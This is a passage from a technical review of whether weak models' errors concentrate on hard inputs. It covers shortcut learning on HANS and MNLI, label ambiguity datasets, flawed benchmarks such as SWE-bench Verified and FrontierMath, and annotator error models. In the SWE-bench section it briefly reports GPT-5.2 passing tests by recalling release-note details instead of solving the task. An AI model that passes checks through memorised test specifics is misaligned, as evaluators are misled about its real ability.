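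*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) compared four pruning methods on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions to see whether the result depends on the method. Rarer classes generally lost accuracy earlier and lost more of it. Removing weights at random damaged common and rare classes alike, even at low levels of pruning. SNIP, which keeps the weights to which the training loss is most sensitive, preserved rare classes best and sometimes improved a class's score. But the researchers fine-tuned the networks after pruning them with SNIP and did not retrain those from which they had removed random or small weights, so the training may explain part of SNIP's advantage. The SNIP results may also be more relevant to weak supervision, because a small weak model likewise learns its task with the capacity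 it has and does not lose weights afterwards. Khalid and colleagues used the same relative measure as Holste and colleagues, so the objection about common classes applies to their results too.

In both studies, rarity is a property of whole classes, so a separate error rate for each disease could describe much of the lost accuracy. Feldman's theory is about rare subtypes within a class, which a per-class error rate would average together with the common ones.

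### Rare facts in language models

These pruning experiments all used image classifiers, so they do not show whether a small language model loses rare facts before common ones. The long-tail theory has some support in text, but that support does not settle the effect of model size. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first test of the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts language experiments among the evidence for the theory, but notes that it is unclear how well some of the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

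The theory also does not imply that a small model must lose the most accuracy on the rarest facts. A large model cannot know a fact that never appeared in its training text, so a smaller model loses no accuracy on such facts. Suppose a large model and a small one have accuracies of 3% and 2% on facts mentioned once, 60% and 20% on facts mentioned 50 times, and 97% and 95% on facts mentioned thousands of times. The small model has its highest error rate on the rarest facts, but the large model gets nearly all of those wrong too. The largest gap between the models, 40 percentage points, is on the facts mentioned 50 times.

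## Do weaker models fail where a shortcut gives the wrong answer?

A weak model can also fail on an input with common words and a plain meaning. Suppose it has to decide whether one sentence implies another. "The doctor paid the actor" does not imply "The actor paid the doctor", but the two sentences contain the same words. In most training examples where the second sentence uses only words from the first, the first does imply the second. A model that relies on word overlap therefore gets most of those examples right and this one wrong. Word overlap is a *shortcut*, a surface feature that predicts the label in most training data but is not what the model is supposed to judge.

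McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the pairs in MNLI whose second sentence uses only words from the first. The shortcut gives the right answer on 2,158 of them (89%) and the wrong one on 261. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with another shortcut, treating the missing negation as a sign of contradiction. That leaves 128 pairs, among 392,702 training examples, from which it could learn that word order matters.

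### The HANS test set

To test for this shortcut, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the first sentence contains every word of the second. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of 30 templates, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer for half the pairs. In some pairs the second sentence rearranges words from the first. In others it repeats an unbroken run of words ("The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced") or a whole clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept"). Every verb appears at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so unfamiliar verbs cannot explain the failures. A model only has to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, so random guessing is right about half the time.

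The researchers trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The HANS figures below are averages over the three kinds of pair.

| Model | MNLI | HANS pairs that fit the shortcut | HANS pairs that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 99% | 2% |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77% | 99% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses a grammatical parse) | 67% | 95% | 6% |
| BERT-base | 84% | 97% | 12% |

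BERT misclassified every pair that swaps the subject and object, as in the doctor and actor example. This is good evidence that errors concentrate, because the templates define the group without using any model's mistakes. However, SPINN, the least accurate model on MNLI, did better than two more accurate models on pairs where the shortcut fails, so lower accuracy does not always mean heavier use of the shortcut.

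People, unlike weaker models, don't do worse where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. On a sample of sentence pairs from HANS, 95 online workers were right on 75% of the pairs where the shortcut works and 77% of those where it fails. Three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT can learn to classify these pairs correctly. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs of the same kinds to the training data, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS. When they left some kinds of pair out of the additions, BERT sometimes failed on those kinds, so it had partly learned the templates. Still, these inputs are "hard" mainly because the original training data rarely contradict the shortcut.

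### Model size and pretraining

*Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports results for six sizes of BERT trained on MNLI.

| Version of BERT | Parameters | MNLI | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 4.4 million | 64.5% | 50.0% |
| Mini | 11.3 million | 72.3% | 51.0% |
| Small | 29.1 million | 76.5% | 50.4% |
| Medium | 41.7 million | 79.6% | 51.0% |
| Base | 110 million | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Large | 340 million | 85.9% | 72.0% |

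Half the pairs in HANS fit the shortcut and half break it, so a model that always follows the shortcut scores 50%. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020), the smallest BERT, Tiny, was right on 99.8% of the pairs that fit the shortcut and 0.4% of those that break it. From Tiny to Medium, accuracy on MNLI rises by 15 points while accuracy on HANS hardly changes. A Medium model that learned from a Tiny one would therefore be stronger in general but no better at these pairs, even if it had gold labels.

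Factors other than model size also affect HANS accuracy. With a different training program, the Base model in *Generalization in NLI* scored 69% on HANS, although its MNLI accuracy barely changed. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that models with similar test scores can differ greatly on HANS. Single runs can therefore mislead about the effect of size, as in Zhong and colleagues' experiments.

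In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) also varied pretraining and averaged over five runs. BERT-base scored 49.9% on HANS without pretraining and 62.5% with it. BERT-large scored 71.4%, but RoBERTa-base, which has BERT-base's design and about ten times as much pretraining text, scored 74.1%. RoBERTa-large scored 77.1%.

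The researchers traced these gains to the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. When they removed MNLI's non-entailment pairs in order of word overlap, starting with the highest, accuracy on HANS fell to near chance for most pretrained models. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause a similar drop. So pretraining helps a model learn more from a few counterexamples, rather than teaching it to distrust word overlap in general.

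Larger models with more pretraining do not always do better where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. In PAWS, a test set based on the Quora questions in QQP, many pairs contain the same words in a different order and have different meanings. The model without pretraining scored 40.6%, BERT-base 36.1%, BERT-large 40.1% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%. Tu and colleagues suggest that the 247 counterexamples in QQP are too few for models to learn to handle such long and grammatically complex sentences.

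### How many errors does a shortcut explain?

HANS shows that a small model can be wrong on nearly every member of a group, but not that the group contains many of the model's errors. Sanh and colleagues' weak model was right on about 67% of MNLI's development set. If it did equally well on the training data, it made about 130,000 errors there. The 261 pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted would be 0.2% of those errors, and the 727 such pairs that Tu and colleagues counted would still be less than 1%.

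Weaker shortcuts affect far more of the data. Many contradictions in MNLI contain a negation, for example, so a model can often guess the label without reading the first sentence. MNLI's "hard" test set consists of examples on which a model that sees only the second sentence does badly. Sanh and colleagues' results on this set allow a comparison that HANS does not, because these are ordinary MNLI examples and were not selected using the errors of either model compared.

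| Model | MNLI, ordinary | MNLI, hard | FEVER, ordinary | FEVER, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest BERT | 66.9% | 46.7% | 69.4% | 43.1% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 77.0% | 85.6% | 55.1% |
| Difference | 17.6 points | 30.3 points | 16.2 points | 12.0 points |

On MNLI, the small model's extra errors fall more heavily on the hard examples, even in relative terms. Its error rate is 2.1 times BERT-base's on ordinary examples and 2.3 times on hard ones. But on FEVER, where a model checks claims against evidence from Wikipedia, the gap between the models is smaller on the balanced test set because BERT-base also loses 30 points there. That test set makes the wording of the claim useless as a clue.

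*AGRO* (2022) likewise finds that larger size and better pretraining raise both average and worst-group accuracy on MNLI without changing the gap between them. So a weak model often fails where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, but whether it trails a stronger model by more there than on other inputs depends on the shortcut and on how much the stronger model relies on it.

### Weak models as shortcut detectors

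If weak models fail where shortcuts mislead, we can use their errors to find those inputs. Sanh and colleagues trained their smallest BERT on MNLI and sorted 1,000 training examples on which it was confident and wrong. The model wrongly predicted contradiction in 46% of them, and nearly all of these had a negation in the second sentence. It wrongly predicted entailment in 51%, and in most of these the two sentences shared at least five words. Both patterns match known shortcuts, and together they cover 86% of the examples. But the researchers chose these 1,000 errors because the model was confident in its answers, and they are under 1% of its estimated total errors. The researchers don't report how common negation and overlap are among the examples the model got right.

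They then used the weak model to train BERT-base. In this method, called a *product of experts*, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$P_{\text{combined}}(y) \propto P_{\text{weak}}(y)\,P_{\text{main}}(y).$$

Training adjusts only the main model so that the combined prediction matches the gold label, and the weak model is discarded afterwards. The main model learns most from examples that the weak model gets confidently wrong. Suppose the main model assigns each class a probability of 0.5 in a two-class task. If the weak model also gives the gold label a probability of 0.5, training proceeds as usual. If the weak model gives it 0.95, the combined prediction is nearly right, and the error signal to the main model is only 0.05. If the weak model gives it 0.05, the signal is 0.95, or 19 times as large.

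| Training of BERT-base | MNLI | HANS pairs that fit the shortcut | HANS pairs that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| Product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| Both combined | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

Accuracy on the shortcut-breaking pairs more than doubles, but part of that gain comes from predicting entailment less often, which lowers accuracy on the other half of HANS by 17 points. Overall accuracy rises from about 62% to 69%.

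Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, made a weak model by training a full-size BERT-base on a small random sample of the data, such as 2,000 examples, for several epochs. To check that early learning favours shortcuts, they marked some MNLI examples with a digit that usually indicated the correct label. Early in training, the model was right on almost every test example where the digit indicated the correct label and wrong on almost every one where it indicated a false label. They then gave less weight to training examples that the weak model answered correctly with high confidence. This raised overall HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 68.6%, close to the 69.2% from a version designed with knowledge of the shortcut. A weak model's reliance on shortcuts can thus result from too little training as well as too few parameters.

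A shortcut also has to be easier to learn than the task. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that colour nearly always predicted the digit. A network trained to name the digit scored 50% on images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96% after training on such images. For a network trained to name the colour, the digit was an equally reliable clue, but accuracy stayed at nearly 100%.

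One method trains two networks. The first learns to exaggerate its early, easy predictions, and the second gives more weight to the examples the first gets wrong. When colour was misleading in only 0.5% of training images, this method raised accuracy from 35% to 63% on test images whose colour was unrelated to the correct answer. The method could hardly have produced such gains if the first network's errors were evenly spread, but these shortcuts were artificial and unusually strong.

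The methods assume that the weak model's confident errors are mostly on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and that a shortcut could produce most of its correct answers. This assumption failed when Sanh and colleagues used a stronger model, with about 41 million parameters, as the weak model. It was confidently right on so many ordinary examples that the main model learned little from them. The main model instead learned roughly the reverse of the shortcut, scoring 97% on HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, 3% on pairs where it gives the right one, and only 28% on MNLI.

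All three methods also need gold labels. When a gold label is wrong and the weak model confidently predicts the correct one, training gives the wrong label extra weight.

### When larger models do worse

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found cases in which small models handled exceptions to a shortcut better than large ones. In the CelebA photographs, few of the men are blond, so gender is a shortcut for hair colour. They trained networks of increasing width, and the error rate in the worst of four groups (blond and non-blond men and women) rose from 25.6% for the narrowest network to over 60% for the widest, although the average error fell. They found the same pattern with Waterbirds, where most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land.

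This happened when training gave rare groups extra weight so that each group counted equally. With ordinary training, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

Their simulation helps explain why. It has 3,000 training examples, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer on 300 of them. The feature that determines the label is noisy, and a rule based on it alone would misclassify about 16%, or roughly 480. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions. With the extra weight, the shortcut's 300 errors count for half the total, so the small model does better with the noisier but more general rule. A large model can fit every training example with either rule. The shortcut leaves it fewer exceptions to memorise, but memorising them does not help it classify new exceptions correctly. When Sagawa and colleagues removed the shortcut or made the groups equally large, greater size no longer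 hurt the worst group.

These results are therefore weak evidence that larger models rely more on shortcuts in ordinary use. Someone who trains on weak labels usually does not know what the rare groups are, so cannot weight them. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) tested ordinary training and found that larger models generally did no worse on the worst group. When the models were pretrained, larger ones did better on the worst group in both Waterbirds and MNLI.

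Pretraining alone does not remove the problem. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment used features from a pretrained network, but they kept that network fixed and trained only a classifier on top. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned all of their models' weights, which may be why the models generalized from the exceptions.

### Newer language models

*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) placed shortcuts in the worked examples of a prompt, without further training, and found that larger models were more likely to follow them. A single occurrence of a shortcut was sometimes enough for a model to follow it.

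*SyPS* (2026) measures how far social cues in a prompt change a model's answers, which is a related effect. The largest model tested, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive on average, but models with 7 to 14 billion differed widely, so size was a poor predictor of sensitivity. Strong models also use ordinary shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models on questions about images, covering 124 misleading patterns, and found that even the best models frequently relied on these patterns. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models associate sentence structures with particular subject areas and lose accuracy when the two no longer match.

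### Confident errors in one direction

On HANS, the smallest BERT predicted entailment for nearly every sentence pair where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Its accuracy on these pairs varied by only about 0.3 points between six runs, so a majority vote among those models would repeat the error. By contrast, a weak model may be close to undecided on an ambiguous review such as "Exactly like all his other films". Over many such reviews, it would wrongly label some positive and others negative, and another training run would change many of those errors.

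Sanh and colleagues also placed the weak model's most uncertain examples and its confident errors on a data map. The uncertain examples were mostly in the ambiguous region, while the confident errors were in the hard-to-learn region. Looking for low-confidence predictions would therefore not find these errors. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines training a strong model on weak labels when such shortcuts are present.

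High word overlap is also an unreliable sign that a weak model's label is wrong. If a weak model answers "entailment" for every MNLI pair with complete overlap, it is wrong on about 11% of them by McCoy and colleagues' count, well below the smallest BERT's overall error rate of 33%. An expert who relabelled all these pairs would find fewer errors per pair than one who chose pairs at random, even though the weak label is wrong on almost every pair where overlap misleads.

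## Are contested examples errors or ambiguous cases?

The correct labels for the doctor and actor examples are indisputable, but those for many other inputs that models find hard are open to dispute. If an input has no single right label, a weak model that disagrees with the gold label may have given a defensible answer, and marking it wrong makes errors seem concentrated on hard inputs. Swayamdipta, Hooker, Zhong and their colleagues all found more label problems among the unusual examples they singled out than among the rest, which gives this objection some support. The extreme version of the objection is that weak models' errors concentrate on hard inputs only because unreliable gold labels do.

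### Three reasons for a mismatch

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of several thousand examples. In one pair from SNLI, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second states that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators thought the first sentence implied the second, so the gold label is "entailment". Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose "neutral", meaning the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. The gold label is almost certainly wrong, and a weak model that answers "neutral" is right.

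In another pair, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the second sentence has the person "falling to safety". The new annotators split evenly, 50 for entailment and 50 for neutral, so both labels are defensible. Nobody chose contradiction, though, and a weak model that did would still be wrong. (A film review has only two possible labels, so if it is truly ambiguous, neither is an error.)

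In the doctor and actor pair, by contrast, the label is clear and BERT missed it.

The weak label does not match the gold label in any of these cases, but the remedies differ. The headphones pair needs a new gold label, the parachute pair needs more than one acceptable label, and the doctor pair needs a better labeler.

Wrong gold labels can also hide errors. A weak model that answers "entailment" for the headphones pair is wrong but is marked correct. Suppose 10 of the 100 hard film reviews have a wrong gold label, and the weak model disagrees with that label on 7 of them. Someone who rechecks only the disagreements will lower the error count from 70 to 63. But on the other 3 reviews the model gave the same wrong label, so the correct count is 66. Rechecking only the disagreements therefore makes the model look better than it is.

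### A hundred labels per item

ChaosNLI, a dataset built by Nie and colleagues, contains 464,500 labels. It covers 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, roughly 15% of each development set, chosen because only three of the five original annotators had agreed on the gold label. It also covers all 1,532 items in the αNLI development set, where the task is to choose which of two events better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its end.

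With so many paid workers, some of the apparent disagreement could be carelessness. Nie and colleagues therefore gave each worker five easy questions first, and about 40% failed for the SNLI and MNLI parts. They trained the rest with feedback and made about one in ten later questions a check with a known answer. Individual workers ended up answering about 92% of such easy questions correctly. Slips alone could therefore explain a label that got 5 or 7 votes out of 100, but not one that got 44.

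The new majority differed from the old gold label on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. That is at least 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, since nobody relabeled the remaining pairs. On αNLI, where the old label came from one person, 11% changed.

The majority label can change even if the original annotators were careful. Suppose 70% of people would choose one label for a pair and 30% would choose another. If a panel of five splits three to two, there is a 30% chance that the three chose the less popular label, which is about the rate of change that Nie and colleagues found. So small panels alone could produce many of the changes.

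Model accuracy followed human agreement closely. Nie and colleagues tested nine models, including several versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on items grouped by how much the 100 annotators agreed. Accuracy fell from about 90% in the groups with the most agreement to about 50% in those with the least, where most models did little better than chance.

They conclude that on such items a model can only guess at the majority opinion. This is probably right for the most evenly split pairs but too strong for contested pairs in general. When Nie and colleagues had a second panel of 100 people label a sample of the items, its majority matched the first panel's on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs. The best model, RoBERTa-large, matched the first panel's majority on only 79% and 64%, but DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, matched it on just 70% and 51%. A larger model could not gain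 this much if the majority labels were random.

Better gold labels also do not always raise a model's accuracy. When Nie and colleagues replaced the old gold labels with the new majority labels, all nine models gained accuracy on the SNLI pairs, but all nine lost about 4 to 7 points on the MNLI pairs. The models had trained on labels from the original annotation projects, so they may have learned those annotators' habits.

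The MNLI figures allow a rough estimate of how much errors concentrate on contested pairs, a group defined by people rather than models. BERT-base is wrong on about 16% of MNLI overall. Contested pairs make up about 16% of the development set, and BERT-base got 40% of them wrong by the old labels, so they account for roughly 40% of its errors. This estimate could be off by a few points because the overall error rate comes from other experiments with slightly different training data. Even if all of BERT-base's errors on contested pairs were defensible, about 60% of its errors would remain.

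### Fifty labels per photograph

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) built a similar dataset for images, called CIFAR-10H, in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They had 2,571 people sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into its ten classes. Each person labeled 200 images and saw an obvious one at regular intervals as an attention check. This produced 511,400 labels, or about 51 per image. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 by 32 pixels, which makes people disagree more. Sharper photographs would presumably have a smaller share of contested images.

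That share also depends heavily on the definition. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports that the annotators were unanimous on only 35.7% of the images, while eight neural networks from three design families were unanimous on 83.5%. On 50.4% of the images, the networks all agreed but the people did not. Singh and Pakrashi describe these as images with several valid labels whose ambiguity the models miss.

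Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used a graded score instead:

$$\text{label uncertainty} = 1 - p_{\text{gold}} + p_{\text{rival}}$$

Here $p_{\text{gold}}$ is the share of annotators who chose the gold label, and $p_{\text{rival}}$ is the share who chose the most popular other label. The score is 0 if everyone chose the gold label, 1 if the gold label ties with the most popular other label, and 2 if everyone chose the same other label. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, and only about 2% score above 0.7.

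The two sets of figures are compatible, because a single dissenter among 51 people breaks unanimity but produces a score of only 0.04. Misclicks alone could explain how rarely people were unanimous. If no image were ambiguous and each person clicked the wrong label at random 2% of the time, all 51 would agree on $0.98^{51}$, or 36%, of the images. Eight such people would agree on 85%, about as often as the eight networks did. Not all the disagreement is random, since the stray votes tend to go to similar classes, such as horse for a deer or dog for a cat. But the 50.4% probably includes many images with one valid label and an occasional misclick.

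Singh and Pakrashi's counts show that people and models struggle with some of the same images. The networks disagreed on about 22% of the images that divided people, compared with 7% of the rest. On FER+, a set of small greyscale faces for which up to ten people each named the emotion, the figures were 54% and 19%.

In Zhang and Evans's study, the images that highly rated models misclassified had an average label uncertainty of 0.17 to 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all images. The more accurate a model was, the more contested its errors were. This makes sense if models stop making plain mistakes first as they improve. It also means that the ambiguity objection applies more to a strong model's errors than to a weak model's, which include more images with a clear label.

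Contested images still account for a small part of the errors. One classifier that Zhang and Evans tested was 89.7% accurate, rising to 90.3% when it could skip the 2% of images with the highest label uncertainty. Those 200 images must therefore have contained about 80 of its 1,030 errors, which is four times their share of the data. The other errors, about 92% of the total, fell on images where the gold label had a clear lead among annotators.

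### Asking annotators for their reasons

Vote counts cannot show whether annotators in the minority misread the sentence or read it in a different but reasonable way. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore asked annotators to explain their labels. They distinguish variation, where annotators choose different labels for valid reasons, from error, where the reason for a label is invalid.

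Their annotators relabeled 500 MNLI items and wrote an explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. They then judged whether each explanation supported its label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses the data, adds that each item had four annotators and that the same people judged the explanations two months later, without knowing who had written each one. They made 7,732 judgements, four per explanation.

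For the headphones pair, one annotator might write that people wear headphones to hear music, and another that she may be listening to a podcast. Both annotators, including the one who wrote the first reason, could then reject it and accept the second. The delay helps because people who no longer remember their answers have less reason to defend them.

The results don't show how common errors are in MNLI as a whole, because the items came from ChaosNLI, for which Nie and colleagues deliberately chose contested pairs. The method also relies on four people to decide what is valid. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether software could find the errors instead. GPT-4 did best, but not as well as people. Newer models may do better.

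The same approach could work for weak labels, even though a small classifier gives no reasons. A weak label would count as wrong only if no annotator had defended it with a reason that others accepted. This is more lenient than requiring a match with the gold label and stricter than accepting any label that received a vote.

### Separating noisy from atypical examples automatically

Collecting reasons for every input is expensive, and a difficulty score alone does not distinguish an atypical example from a mislabeled one. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) expected that more data would help a model with an atypical image but not with a wrong label. They built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 60% of the images were typical, 20% were atypical and 20% had randomly shuffled labels. In one version, each typical image appeared twice and each atypical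 one once. In another, the atypical images were those with the lowest scores on an existing measure of consistency with the rest of the data.

D'souza and colleagues then trained a network and ranked the images by the probability it gave to each training label. In ordinary training, atypical and mislabeled images both ranked low, and by the end their ranks overlapped too much to tell them apart. When they also showed the network randomly flipped and cropped copies, the atypical images rose in the ranking, while most mislabeled ones stayed at the bottom until the network began to memorise them late in training. Flipping and cropping only the 20% of images with the lowest probabilities, from the fourth pass through the data onward, separated the two groups best, and the separation lasted until the end of training.

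Targeting also gave the highest test accuracy on CIFAR-10. On the version with duplicates, accuracy was 83.1% with targeting, 67.7% when every image was treated and 60.7% when none were. On CIFAR-100, treating every image gave higher accuracy than targeting (54.3% against 48.8%), so the method that best separates the groups does not always give the highest accuracy.

However, the label noise in this experiment was random. If a weak model's errors follow a rule, extra copies may make the wrong labels easier to learn, and the mislabeled examples would then look like atypical examples with correct labels. The experiment also had no separate group of ambiguous images. Extra copies of an evenly disputed image would not settle its label, so the method might well group it with the mislabeled images.

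Zhang and Evans applied *confident learning* to CIFAR-10. This method uses a model's predicted probabilities to find likely label errors. The errors it flagged did not match the ones people recognised, which is another reason for caution.

### Faulty answers in current benchmarks

Benchmarks for strong models still contain many faulty answers after expert review. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix a reported software bug, and automatic tests serve as the gold label by determining whether the fix worked. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI released the 500 it considered sound.

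OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 82 problems (59.4%). Of the 138 problems, 35.5% had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One set of tests required a function with a particular name that the task never mentioned. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide and checked for things that were not in the description. One task described a single fault, but its tests came from a fix that covered three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

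The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model had often failed. If none of the other 362 problems had flawed tests or descriptions, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16%. The audit supports the ambiguity objection in one respect, since flaws in the tests or the description made more than half of the often-failed problems impossible or extremely difficult.

Flawed tests can also give undeserved credit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning contained details from the software's release notes, including a parameter that the tests required but the task did not clearly ask for. Someone comparing a weak model with a strong one could mistake this sort of memory for greater skill on hard problems.

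OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks too. That rate covers all the public tasks, not just those that models fail.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had a similar flaw. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI revised the set in June, correcting 135 of the 350 problems and removing 12. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. If every error had made the expected answer wrong, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 58% on the original version.

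These errors were not more common among the hardest problems. The changes affected 38% of the problems in Tier 4, the most difficult level (19 of 50), and 43% of those in the other tiers (128 of 300). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections and the ranking of models stayed similar. The faulty answers had lowered all the models' scores without making the top tier look especially hard. If Epoch had defined the hardest problems as the ones that models kept failing, the faulty ones would have been concentrated in that group. Whether incorrect gold labels create a false concentration therefore depends largely on how researchers choose the hard inputs.

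### How much concentration would remain

Suppose annotators recheck the thousand film reviews and find that 20 of the weak model's 70 errors on hard reviews are defensible answers. The weak model then has 50 real errors on the hard reviews and 36 on the easy ones. The hard reviews, which are a tenth of the inputs, still account for 58% of its 86 errors, down from 66%. Its error rate on hard reviews drops from 70% to 50%, which is still more than twelve times the 4% on easy reviews.

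Another approach is to drop the ambiguous reviews. If the weak model happened to match the gold label on 10 more of them, this removes 30 reviews and leaves 50 errors on the other 70 hard reviews. That is an error rate of 71%, about the same as at the start. Accepting both answers lowers the rate because it counts the model as correct on every ambiguous review, whichever answer it gives. A study should state which method it uses and apply the same method to easy inputs.

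The concentration would vanish only if the error rate on hard reviews fell to 4%, which would require at least 66 of the 70 errors (94%) to be defensible. The highest rates of label problems in real data are much lower. Guo found wrong labels on 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers misclassified, and OpenAI's figure was 59.4%. Both figures are for inputs on which strong models fail, where label problems are probably most common. If 60% of the weak model's errors on hard reviews were defensible, 28 would remain, and the error rate would still be seven times the rate on easy reviews.

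A direct test would use scores from other models to pick the hard inputs. Informed annotators would then list every label they could justify for a sample of hard and easy inputs, without seeing the weak or gold labels. If weak labels fell outside these lists equally often in both groups, the concentration would be an artefact of ambiguity. A stricter check would use only inputs for which every annotator listed the same single label, because ambiguity cannot explain errors there. HANS comes close to this for one kind of input, since linguists accepted nearly all of its labels and BERT still failed on most of the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong label.

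## Do human annotators' errors follow item difficulty?

Weak supervisors are often people, such as the crowd workers and students who label much of models' training data. The best-known model of annotators' errors does not account for item difficulty.

### One error table per annotator

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) models observers' errors in patient records, where the true answer may be unavailable. The model gives each annotator a separate confusion table, which is a transition matrix for one person. If an annotator labels 80% of positive reviews and 70% of negative reviews correctly, the model assigns every positive review the same 20% risk of a wrong label from that annotator, however odd its wording.

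The tables can be estimated without gold labels by alternating two steps. The first uses the current tables to calculate the probability of each label for every item. The second treats those probabilities as fractional gold labels and recounts each annotator's errors.

Suppose that in the current tables Ann is right 90% of the time and Bob and Cat are right 60% of the time, and that positive and negative reviews are equally common. Ann calls a review positive, and the other two call it negative. The positive label gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the negative label 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so the review has a 0.8 probability of being positive, even though most of the annotators called it negative. In the second step, it counts as 0.8 of a positive review that Ann labeled correctly and 0.2 of a negative review that she labeled incorrectly. The steps repeat until the tables stop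 changing.

The information about accuracy comes from how often annotators agree. If two annotators err independently and have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ in both classes, then

$$2 \cdot P(\text{agree}) - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1).$$

Ann agrees with each of the others on 58% of reviews, while Bob and Cat agree on 52%. The left side is therefore 0.16 for each pair that includes Ann and 0.04 for Bob and Cat. If the annotators are right more often than wrong, Ann's accuracy must be 0.9 and Bob's and Cat's must each be 0.6. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) note in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* that such models typically have a second solution, in which the classes are swapped and the annotators are mostly wrong, and they add a constraint that can exclude it.

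This calculation assumes that annotators err independently, which is false when they find the same items hard. Suppose three annotators each mislabel 4% of the easy reviews and 70% of the hard ones, like the weak model in the thousand-review example, and err independently within each group. Each pair agrees on 88.9% of the reviews, which gives an estimated error rate of 5.9%, while the real rate is 10.6%. The estimate is too low because the method counts their shared mistakes as agreement on the truth. With only three annotators, the labels can't be used to detect the problem, because a model that ignores item difficulty fits them perfectly.

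### Adding difficulty

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, gave each item its own difficulty. In their model, called GLAD, the chance that annotator $i$ labels item $j$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\alpha_i \beta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i \beta_j}},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the annotator's ability and $\beta_j$, which is always positive, is the item's easiness. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1.5, and 55% of the time if the easiness is 0.1.

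In GLAD, the chance of a correct label approaches 50% as an item's easiness approaches zero, and for an annotator with positive ability it never falls below 50%. GLAD can therefore describe an item that leaves people guessing but not one that misleads most of them. Giving annotators negative ability doesn't solve this, because they would then be wrong more often than right on every item, and most often on the easiest ones.

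The Rasch model, which Kordi and colleagues used to score questions for language models, subtracts difficulty from ability and has no such floor. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) describes annotation models that use the same subtraction.

| Item, for an annotator with ability 2 | GLAD, σ(ability × easiness) | Rasch, σ(ability − difficulty) |
|---|---|---|
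| Easy | 95% (easiness 1.5) | 95% (difficulty −1) |
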